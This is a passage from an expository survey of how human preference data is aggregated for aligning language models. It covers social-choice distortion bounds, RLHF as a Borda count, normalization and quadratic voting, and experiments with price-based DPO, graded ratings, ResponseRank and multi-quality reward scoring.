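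Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(T / 2) × (1 + e^(−T)) / (1 − e^(−T)).

The limit is 1.08 at a temperature of 1, 2.5 at 5, 5 at 10 and 25 at 50. At temperatures above about 5, it is very close to half the temperature. It does not grow with the number of options, so mistakes remove the growth that makes error-free ballots so unreliable.

Some loss remains because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens for large gaps. Gölz and colleagues contrast it with an earlier model in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to its value. In that model, the vote count estimates total value directly, and the best option wins given enough votes. Under Bradley–Terry, someone whose gap is 1 is less than ten times as likely to vote reliably as someone whose gap is 0.1, so strong preferences count for too little.

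Their proof uses a population in which this flattening hides the best option completely. Suppose there are 100 options and the temperature is 10. One person in 21 values option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 20 value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. A's average benefit is 0.048 and every other option's is 0.0095, so A is five times as good. In a contest between A and any other option, the person who values A votes for it almost every time, while the other 20 lean very slightly toward the other option. These effects balance, so the vote splits 50–50, as it does on every other pair. A developer therefore cannot tell from the votes which option is A and can only guess.

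*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) points out that a simple majority vote achieves the best possible guarantee when there are only two options. With more options, a training method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method treats training as a game between two versions of the language model, instead of giving each answer a score. Each version writes an answer, and the one whose answer more people would prefer wins. The aim is a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. If one answer beats every other head to head, the model should always give it. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the model should divide its replies among all three.

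Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's guarantee holds regardless of which pairs the developer shows people and how tightly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The proof applies to the exact solution of the game, but Halpern and colleagues note that for open-ended text, developers can only approximate that solution by training the model against versions of itself.

### What RLHF does with the same votes

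RLHF gives every answer a single score, even when annotators disagree for reasons that the data don't record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) proves that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it.

Standard reward training ranks answers by their average win rate, which gives the same order as a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues prove this for an idealized case with unlimited votes and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates.

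The Borda count is only one of many ways to combine votes, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C for having the fewest first places, transfers those six votes, and elects A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of these majorities and elects B. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions makes one person a dictator. Developers therefore have to choose among imperfect rules,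 though those who use RLHF may not realize that they have made this choice.

The Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. Halpern and colleagues note that critics of the rule see this as a bias toward blandness. But the rule doesn't reliably protect compromises. It rewards winning often, so an option that is always a close second can still lose, as strategy C did in the previous section.

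Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Under Copeland's rule, the 23 voters would produce a three-way tie. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* proves that Copeland's distortion is at most twice the limit in Gölz and colleagues' formula. The Borda count has a weaker guarantee. At a high temperature T, its distortion is at least about T, and the best proven upper bound is about T²/4.

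Those figures leave out RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues found that, with the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with the temperature. It can even be unlimited if the developer's choices of the two answers in each pair are correlated.

The argument uses three answers, X, Y and Z, and a temperature of 10. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 value Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while the remaining person values Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. On average, X is then worth about 0.1 and Y only 0.001. If Z makes up 99.9% of the answers that annotators see, nearly every vote on X or Y compares it with Z. X wins 0.06% of its votes against Z. Y wins 0.10%, because the one person who values it almost always votes for it. RLHF therefore gives Y a higher score than X.

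This would do no harm if the model could learn to write Z, the best answer and the one with the highest score. But suppose the starting model writes X and Y half the time each and Z almost never. The penalty then stops the model from learning to write Z, and training moves it from X to Y, which is worth a hundredth as much as X. X would win 73% of the vote against Y, but the data contain hardly any direct comparisons between them.

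Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people voted on and the answers the starting model writes. The earlier paper had left open what happens when the two sources match. Oko and colleagues study a version of RLHF that caps the scores. In a representative case, this method's distortion grows in proportion to T × B, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in one source to its frequency in the other. If the two sources match, distortion grows only in proportion to T, which is the best any method can do, up to a constant factor.

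B is a logarithm, so it rises slowly. An answer that is 1,000 times as common in one source as in another gives a B of 6.9, and one that is a million times as common gives 13.8. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree. With this reply, the most alarming result no longer applies to a developer who collects votes on answers from the model it is about to tune, though a developer who reuses votes on other models' answers has less protection.

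Actual tastes may also be far from the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used a public taste test in which 3,369 people rated four coffees. They turned the ratings into one error-free vote per person, trained on most of the votes, and measured benefit using the ratings of the people left out. The theory gives no guarantee for error-free votes, but Nash learning had an average distortion of only 1.28 in whichever of six overlapping groups fared worst. One group was all the participants, and others were people who shared a trait such as age or coffee expertise.

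Training on everyone's votes raised the average benefit but left several groups worse off. Serving the four coffees equally often did better for the worst-off group, with a distortion of 1.12. When Brodkey and colleagues let the trained method serve different mixes to different groups, distortion fell to 1.08. These losses are modest, but no one in a coffee tasting stands to lose as much as a screen-reader user who is given a diagram.

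### A second vote from the same person

The limit on single votes applies when the developer knows nothing about how a person's values for different answers are related. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that, under much stronger assumptions, one error-free vote per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit.

They assume that a list of numbers describes each answer's features, and that a person's value for an answer is a weighted sum of those numbers (the linear-utility assumption). They also assume that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, and that the developer can produce a pair of answers that differ in any combination of features.

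To see why one vote per person is enough, suppose the developer offers each person a random trade-off between features and records the trade if the person accepts it, or the opposite trade if they don't. If one person voted on every possible trade, the average of their recorded trades would point exactly in the direction of their weights. The developer gets only one vote from each person, but with many people, the average of all the recorded trades points in the direction of the population's average weights, which determine which answer has the highest average benefit.

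The argument depends heavily on the condition on the squares, which means that people care equally strongly overall and differ only in what they care about. The screen-reader users have ten times as much at stake as the relatives, and the model can't represent that unless the relatives care much more about something else.

Average benefit also doesn't show how evenly people share it. An answer worth 2 to everyone and an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest have the same average. A developer who dislikes inequality might subtract half the standard deviation from each average, which leaves the first answer at 2 and reduces the second to 1.5. Ge and colleagues prove that this calculation can't be done with only one vote per person.

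Suppose half of a chatbot's users want blunt answers and half want gentle ones, while half want long answers and half want short ones. If the users who want blunt answers also want long ones, and the rest want gentle, short ones, then a blunt, long answer gives half the users both things they want and the other half neither. If instead the users who want blunt answers want short ones, and the rest want gentle, long ones, the same answer gives everyone exactly one of the two things they want.

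If each person votes only once, on either bluntness or length, the votes split 50–50 in both populations. Votes between a blunt, long answer and a gentle, short one also split 50–50 in both, because users in the first population divide into two opposed camps and users in the second are indifferent and pick at random. But if each person votes on bluntness and then on length, the developer can see which preferences go together and tell the two populations apart.

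A single graded comparison can also tell the two populations apart. If people compared the blunt, long answer with the gentle, short one, everyone in the first population would call one of them "much better," and nobody in the second would. Ge and colleagues prove that either two linked votes or one graded comparison is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in the population, and with it any measure of inequality. Binary votes can therefore work as well as a finer question, as long as the developer knows which votes came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result when people pick the best of three answers.

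Without the linear-utility assumption, a developer can estimate the size of each person's gap by asking them the same question several times. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculated how many repeats it takes to rank AI models by average benefit. An obvious method is to estimate each person's gap, cap the estimate at the largest possible gap, and average the results. The cap creates a bias because estimates for people with the largest gap can be too low but never too high. This method needs about 100 times as many repeats from each person to detect a difference of 0.01 between models as it does to detect a difference of 0.1.

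Aiyer and Shao found better methods, which let individual estimates fall outside the possible range so that their errors nearly cancel in the average. The number of repeats needed then grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so the same improvement in precision roughly doubles the number of repeats. They prove that no method can achieve slower growth. But even a few repeats can be hard to get. In January 2024, LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also assumes that every repeat is a fresh judgment, but someone who remembers their last vote may just repeat it.

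Response times may be an easier source of information to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can learn the average preference from one vote per anonymous person by also recording how long each vote took. The paper uses a standard model from psychology in which a person decides once the evidence for one option builds up to a threshold. The larger the gap in value between the options, the sooner the person tends to decide. The paper's formula estimates each person's gap from their choice and response time.

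Tests of the method used simulated votes and an experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. Estimates from choices alone kept a fixed error no matter how many votes they used, while estimates that included response times did not. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. It also faces a difficulty from the previous section, since an obvious spelling mistake leads to a quick decision too. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody knows how well the method would work on long chatbot answers, where people spend much of the time reading.

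### Exaggeration

The charity could ask users to score both styles from 0 to 1 and choose the one with the higher average. If users scored honestly, B would win by 0.70 to 0.36. But if the relatives give A, the style they prefer, a 1 and B a 0, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, as in the error-free vote. If everyone exaggerates their scores this way, the finer scale carries no more information than a binary vote.

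Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, note that scoring of this kind would maximize total benefit if people were honest, but that people can sometimes gain by lying. They designed a partly random rule that uses only rankings and makes honesty the best policy. With m options, it guarantees a share of the best possible benefit proportional to m^(−3/4). For 16 options that share is one eighth, up to a constant factor, so protecting against lying can sacrifice much of the benefit.

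Binary votes can also reward dishonesty. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences because RLHF acts as a Borda count. In the example with 23 voters, nine people rank B first, C second and A last, and C wins by one point. If two of them pretend to rank C last, C drops to 23 points and B wins with 24. If all nine do it, A wins with 29, which is the result they like least.

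One solution is to count each question separately. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that people then have no reason to lie if utilities are linear, the system reduces each person's view to a yes or no on every question, and an extra vote for an option never hurts that option. People can't exaggerate how strongly they feel, because the system doesn't record it, and a vote on one question can't affect another. This is an argument for binary votes, though the charity would again choose the diagram.

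How much people exaggerate probably depends on what they stand to gain. A contractor paid hourly to rate answers about warfarin has little reason to inflate a score, but someone taking part in a public consultation on how chatbots should discuss abortion may have a strong one. In Coyne's terms, the risk of exaggeration is greatest where annotators have authority of their own, which is also where the developer has the most reason to care how strongly people feel.

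### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Even honest scores may not be comparable between people. When the charity calculates an average of 0.70, it assumes that a value of 1 means the same for a relative as for a screen-reader user. Economists have long debated whether such comparisons are justified. Echenique and colleagues cite a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, which traces Arrow's theorem to the assumption that preferences are purely ordinal and cannot be compared between people. If some comparison is possible, maximizing the average becomes a coherent goal.

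Methods that infer strength of preference from mistakes also rely on such a comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the product of temperature and value, so someone with a gap of 0.1 and a temperature of 50 votes like someone with a gap of 1 and a temperature of 5. Assuming that everyone has the same temperature therefore means treating careful people as if they cared more. If nobody's values changed, but the relatives in the charity's vote had a temperature of 50 and the screen-reader users had a temperature of 5, A would win with 60%.

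A common remedy is normalization, which rescales each person's scores to a common standard. Mandal and colleagues compare their version, in which each person's values add up to 1, to "one voter, one vote," because it stops anyone from dominating the total with very high numbers. Other versions stretch each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, or divide them by their spread, as Whitfill and Slocum do with prices. The choice between versions can decide the winner:

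| Treatment of the charity's scores | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Each person's scores add up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Each person's scores run from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Scores run from 0 to 1, after adding a third style worth 0 to everyone | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With two options, rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 turns them back into votes, and A wins. Adding a third style that nobody wants makes B win, because the relatives' rescaled scores for A and B are then close together. A developer who normalizes scores this way therefore needs to choose the full set of options carefully.

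Normalization also removes real differences in what people have at stake. Someone who hardly cares about any of the options gets the same total influence as someone whose health depends on them. Normalization also limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. If each person's scores must add up to 1, the relatives can still give the full 1 to A and win.

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed in the early 2010s, discourages exaggeration by having people buy votes from a fixed budget of credits that must cover several questions. Buying n votes on a question costs n² credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and three cost 9. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, people stop buying when the next vote is no longer worth the credits. Someone who cares ten times as much about a question should therefore buy about ten times as many votes. If each of 60 relatives bought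 one vote for A and each of 40 screen-reader users bought ten for B, B would win by 400 votes to 60.

That proportion holds only if people value their credits equally and think a vote has the same chance of mattering. If credits cost money, wealthier people can buy more influence. If everyone gets the same number of free credits, quadratic voting has the same weakness as normalization, since people with little at stake get as large a budget as people with a lot. Quadratic voting is also open to fraud, because credits buy more votes when they are split across accounts. One account with 100 credits can buy ten votes on a question, but four accounts with 25 credits each can buy five apiece, for a total of 20.

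Credits also need other uses. If there is only one question, everyone should spend the whole budget on it, and the result is an ordinary vote. An AI developer could give each annotator 100 credits for a batch of 50 comparisons, but the batch would have to mix trivial and serious differences. Otherwise annotators would have no reason to save credits for the comparisons that matter most.

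## Training experiments with coarse and fine labels

The results so far show what votes can leave out, but not whether finer answers from real annotators would produce a better chatbot. One way to test this is to train two copies of the same model, one on votes and one on finer answers about the same material, and compare them. In several such experiments, the model trained on finer labels did better, though often for reasons that have little to do with annotators stating how strongly they feel.

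### Asking annotators for a price

Whitfill and Slocum tested their proposal to collect prices instead of votes. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience judging chatbots, and paid them about $15 an hour. For each prompt, annotators ranked two answers and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. For part of the data, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Anthropic and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena).

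The extreme values look sensible. One annotator put a value of 6.34 on getting a list of common data structures instead of only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The difference between two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one a little more formal and informative, was valued at 0.13. Annotators reported that giving a value took 6–10% longer than voting.

To use the prices, Whitfill and Slocum changed the quantity that DPO tries to make small. Let g be the gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer, which in DPO measures how far training has shifted the model toward the one and away from the other. Let w be the annotator's price. The two versions are:

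- **Ordinary DPO:** −log(1 / (1 + exp(−g)))
- **Cardinal DPO:** (g − w)²

The ordinary loss keeps shrinking as the gap g grows, so training keeps pushing every gap wider, whatever is at stake. The cardinal loss is smallest when the gap equals the price, so training widens the gap to 0.2 for a style fix priced at 0.2 and to 5 for a medical fix priced at 5. When both gaps start at zero, cardinal DPO pushes 25 times as hard on the medical fix, while ordinary DPO pushes equally hard on both. With enough accurate prices, the impossibility theorem no longer applies and cardinal DPO finds the best model.

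The model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than the model trained on votes. So the prices contained some information, although training on prices gives a model an advantage at predicting them.

### Three tests of price-based training

The clearest result came from a deliberately small problem in which two models gave different answers to only three prompts. Annotators voted and named a price on each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method set only one number, the weight on one model relative to the other. Across 401 cases, cardinal DPO favored the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16, with both counted as right when the annotator was indifferent.

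Votes alone were therefore enough in most cases, and the remaining advantage may be somewhat inflated. The annotators had already put prices on the three differences, so some may have judged the whole models by adding up those prices. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

Their next experiment trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on labels simulated by a reward model. Ordinary DPO received only which of two answers the reward model scored higher, while cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the scores. Cardinal DPO's gain in average reward over the starting model was 50% larger, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The two methods performed about equally on pairs with a small difference in value, and cardinal DPO's advantage grew with the difference.

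But these labels contained no errors, because the same reward model produced them and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows how much perfect information about strength would help. Prices from human annotators are much less reliable. On a small set of shared examples, the five annotators agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

The last experiment repeated the training with the human prices:

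| Measure | Trained on votes | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Favors the preferred answer when the difference is substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favors the preferred answer when the difference is stylistic | 66.7% | 55.6% |
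| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Prices hardly changed the model's overall accuracy, but they changed which pairs it got right. It became more accurate where more was at stake and less accurate on style, as the theory predicts. A developer who cares about polish would consider the lower accuracy on style a loss.

The model trained on prices did better at all three training settings, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both models performed close to chance overall, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for this experiment. The advantage also varied too much to support any one estimate. On price-weighted pairs, it was 4 percentage points at the main setting, 28 points when they let the model move further from its starting point, and 5 points when they held it closer. At that last setting, both models favored the preferred answer only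 about a third of the time or less.

Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but the increase is 2.1 percentage points, and both models won less than 6% of their contests. On three benchmarks of knowledge and truthfulness, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

### What a stated price measures

Economists have long worried that people name different prices when they don't have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum think real and hypothetical prices are not very different, and cite a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues. If annotators overstated every price by the same factor, it would do no harm, because the method divides each person's prices by the spread of those prices. But if they overstated some prices more than others, training would favor whatever sounds important. For example, an annotator might name $40 for a safety warning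 because it sounds responsible, but be willing to pay only $5.

The annotators also had to price answers to other people's questions. An annotator who has never taken warfarin must imagine being a patient to price the correct warning, and may have little idea what it is worth.

A dollar also means less to rich people than to poor people. Suppose a wealthy annotator would pay $40 for the warning and $4 for a clearer layout, while a poorer annotator would pay $10 and $1. The raw prices give the wealthy annotator four times as much influence. Dividing each annotator's prices by their spread would equalize that influence but, like any normalization, would also hide any real difference in how much the two care.

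This is a smaller problem for Whitfill and Slocum because they treat annotators as stand-ins for a single developer and are not trying to balance different people's interests. A public consultation that collected prices would have to decide how much weight to give each person's dollar.

### The same ratings at three levels of detail

Rating scales avoid the problem of money. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a finer scale improves training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored model wrote the answers, so many were offensive. Participants used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether they agreed that an answer was toxic. They also rated four other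 qualities. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, or about three per answer.

Ali and colleagues then made coarser copies of the ratings. For a three-point version, they merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". For a binary version, they also dropped the neutral ratings. They used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

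Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ones. The five-point reduction was 22% larger than the binary one, and Ali and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0141 for this difference. That implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.009 to 0.079 for the gap of 0.044, so the true advantage could be from about 5% to 40%. The p-value they give for five points against three, 0.0140, may be a misprint, because that gap is much smaller and they call the result marginal.

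Dropping the neutral answers also removed data from the binary version, and merging categories probably removed more. DPO learns from pairs, and Ali and colleagues paired each higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Answers with the same rating can't form such a pair, and a coarser scale produces more ties. If people used all five points equally often, two ratings picked at random would differ 80% of the time on the five-point scale and 64% on the three-point scale. Only 32% of the same random pairs would be usable in the binary version. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs in each version, so the binary models may have done worse partly because they had less training data.

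The models trained on the five-point version also did not learn how much worse one answer was than another, because DPO received only a winner and a loser each time, as it would from a vote. The finer scale could help by showing which of two mildly toxic answers was worse, but that is ordinal information. The experiment therefore supports collecting finer ratings more than it supports training on preference strength.

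### Keeping disagreement

The same study compared ways of handling disagreement among raters, which occurred on about 85% of answers. All five versions in the table used the five-point scale.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater at random | 0.146 |
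| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Training on every rating did 53% better than training on the majority vote. It also used about three times as many labels, but this probably explains little of the difference, since averaging the ratings left only one label per answer and did almost as well.

A likelier explanation is that majority vote works badly with three raters and five options. If people used the options equally often, all three raters would choose different ones 48% of the time. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which keeps one rater's opinion and discards the other two, so majority vote did little better than using one random rater. Averaging the ratings, or training on all of them, lets the raters' errors partly cancel. The unanimous version performed worst, but it used only about 15% of the answers.

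Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. Their results are a good reason not to discard ratings, but they don't show that minority opinions in particular made the models less toxic. The choice of raters affected toxicity nearly as much as the choice between a five-point and a two-point scale. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

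All these results concern toxic answers to questions about gender, as scored by an AI judge. That judge agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers. The participants never saw the trained models' answers, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred the models that learned from finer ratings.

### Using only the order of strength

Whitfill and Slocum's method needs prices whose sizes are meaningful. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only how preferences rank by strength, and only where they can be compared fairly.

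Suppose one annotator takes 2 seconds to choose between the warfarin answers and 9 seconds to choose between two phrasings. A second, slower annotator takes 12 and 30 seconds. If quick decisions indicate strong preferences, both annotators had stronger preferences about the warfarin answers than about the phrasings. But pooling the times would suggest that the first annotator's preference about phrasing (9 seconds) was stronger than the second annotator's preference about warfarin (12 seconds). ResponseRank avoids this by sorting each annotator's comparisons separately and then discarding the times. It could also sort them by a stated grade or by the share of annotators who agreed.

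The reward model then learns scores that fit both the votes and the order. For two comparisons, let s1 be the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers in the stronger one, and s2 the gap in the weaker one. Training raises this probability:

P = exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2) + 1) × exp(s2) / (exp(s2) + 1)

If the reward model gives the stronger preference a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the probability is 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 0.22. The 1 in each denominator stands for a dummy comparison with a gap of zero, which penalizes the reward model for scoring a rejected answer above the preferred one. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can mix votes that have a strength signal with votes that don't.

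In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair of chatbot answers and stated whether their preference was clear or slight. They trained reward models with different strength signals, repeated each experiment 30 times, and tested the models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

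Agreement among the four annotators worked best. It raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry training and matched that method's result with about 30% fewer pairs. The annotators' own labels of "clear" or "slight" added only 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response times did poorly. MultiPref's annotators also had to grade and explain their choices, so their times may not reflect how quickly they decided. The result is still a warning for anyone hoping to use response times as information that takes no extra effort to collect.

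The most useful signal in this experiment came from counting several people's choices, while asking directly about strength added little. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because self-reported strength is noisy and because the method can only rank comparisons that have different labels, which were unevenly distributed. A two-level label is also a very limited test of graded comparisons.

Part of the benefit may be unrelated to preference strength. Even random rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry model on held-out MultiPref data, apparently because ranking made the reward model less likely to memorize its training examples. Random rankings gave no such benefit on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there seems to depend on real information about agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues did not tune a chatbot with these reward models. They trained programs on simulated movement and driving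 tasks, where ResponseRank generally helped, but often by less than the margin of error.

### Adding a margin

A simpler way to use graded comparisons is to demand a bigger score gap when the preference is stronger. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, trace this idea to Meta's Llama 2, whose developers recorded whether one answer was "significantly" or only "slightly" better. The method subtracts a margin m from the gap in the ordinary training formula:

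−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(g − m))))

Suppose the preferred answer already scores 1 point above the rejected one. With no margin, the model gives the vote a probability of 73%, which leaves little to correct. With a margin of 1, the probability is 50%, and training pushes almost twice as hard to widen the gap. Unlike cardinal DPO, this method never penalizes a gap for being too wide.

To train a reward model on degrees of agreement without collecting new human labels, Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama-3 70B vote ten times on each pair in four existing datasets. They converted the votes into margins, so a 10–0 result gave a margin of 1, an 8–2 result gave 0.6, and a 5–5 result gave 0. They trained a small reward model with these margins and tested it on 150 new pairs. Three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer, and the team measured how closely the reward model's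 predictions followed those estimates.

The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer. It rose more, from 0.38 to 0.49, on two datasets that the reward model had not trained on, but those results come from just 50 pairs. The labels were also guesses, since an AI system supplied the training votes and three people estimated what the public would think.

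If the artificial votes split 5–5, the margin is zero, and training still pushes the model toward whichever answer the original annotator chose, as it would without the method. The model therefore doesn't learn from the margin that the pair is contested. The margin only makes training push harder on pairs where the votes agree.

### How reward models score contested pairs

That limitation matters because many pairs are contested. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual annotators' judgments in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset with scores from 1 to 5. Annotators had more than trivial disagreements about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of these disagreements reflected taste or different readings of the prompt, and error was a minor cause. Answer length was the most common source, contributing to about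 four in ten disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score one answer well above the other even when annotators disagree about which is better. Ideally, the gap would be large when annotators agree and small when they don't. One model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. It put the preferred answer 1.57 points ahead on average when annotators agreed, 1.34 points ahead when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 points ahead when most of them considered the pair tied.

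This model was trained on five-point scores, so a finer scale did not solve the problem. Training on every annotator's label did not solve it either. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a reward model would rank a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair that annotators agreed on. Standard models, including two public ones with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored between 40% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

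A reward model that gives each answer one number has no separate way to represent disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict an average and a spread for each answer. These models learned from every annotator's label and distinguished ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. They were about as accurate as the standard models at predicting which answer people preferred, but they did not identify contested pairs reliably, succeeding 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. An earlier method that also predicted a spread, but ignored ties and grades, scored 55% and 57%. Graded labels may account for some of the improvement, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

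AI judges have a similar weakness. With Arena-Hard's judging instructions, the AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that human judges disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. A better Arena-Hard score, such as that of Whitfill and Slocum's price-trained model, can therefore include wins on questions that divide human judges.

### Equal labels and equal budgets

None of these experiments randomly assigned some annotators to cast votes and others to give finer answers. Whitfill and Slocum took votes and prices from the same people, and Ali and colleagues converted one set of ratings into another. Both designs keep the material identical, but they can't show whether the question changes how people judge. Someone who has to name a price may look harder for a medical error, which would improve their vote as well.

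The comparisons also hold the number of examples fixed rather than the annotation effort. If prices take 6–10% longer to collect than votes, a developer could collect 6–10% more votes in the same time, which is unlikely to close a large gap. The agreement signal in ResponseRank takes much more effort because it needs four annotators for each pair. The same effort could have produced single votes on four times as many pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues measure the saving in pairs, so their result doesn't show which approach would produce the better reward model for the same effort.

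Model size may matter too. The language models tuned on human labels in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters. A much larger model may already have learned from its training text that a dangerous medical error matters more than a spelling mistake, and so benefit less from labels that say how much each error matters. But it might also make better use of those labels. Experiments on small models can't show which effect is larger.

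## Ratings on several qualities and written reasons

Prices, grades and margins record how much an annotator preferred one answer, but not why. A developer can capture the reason by asking annotators to rate each answer on several qualities or to explain their choice in words.

### Rating qualities and combining the scores

The developer chooses qualities such as accuracy, safety and clarity, and annotators rate every answer on each one. The reward model then learns to predict a separate score for each quality. RLHF optimizes a single number, so the developer has to combine the scores, usually as a weighted sum.

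The weights can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose answer C to the warfarin question gives the correct warning in plain, friendly language but leaves out what to do if bleeding starts. The table compares it with answer A, which is correct but stiff, under two sets of weights.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Clarity | Total with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | Total with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 |
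|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Answer C | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

A wins whenever the weight on safety is more than one and a half times the weight on clarity. An annotator who chooses between A and C makes this trade-off when voting, while separate ratings leave it to whoever sets the weights. Outsiders can then inspect the weights, and the developer can change them without collecting new ratings. But the ratings contain no information about what the weights should be.

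Asking people how much each quality matters isn't enough to determine how to weight the qualities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which people stated their priorities and then rated chatbot answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave helpfulness an average importance of 90, factuality 89, fluency 87 and safety about 80. Someone who rates all of these as very important hasn't revealed how much clarity they would give up for more safety. Researchers can instead use surveys to estimate the weights from people's choices, as a later section explains.

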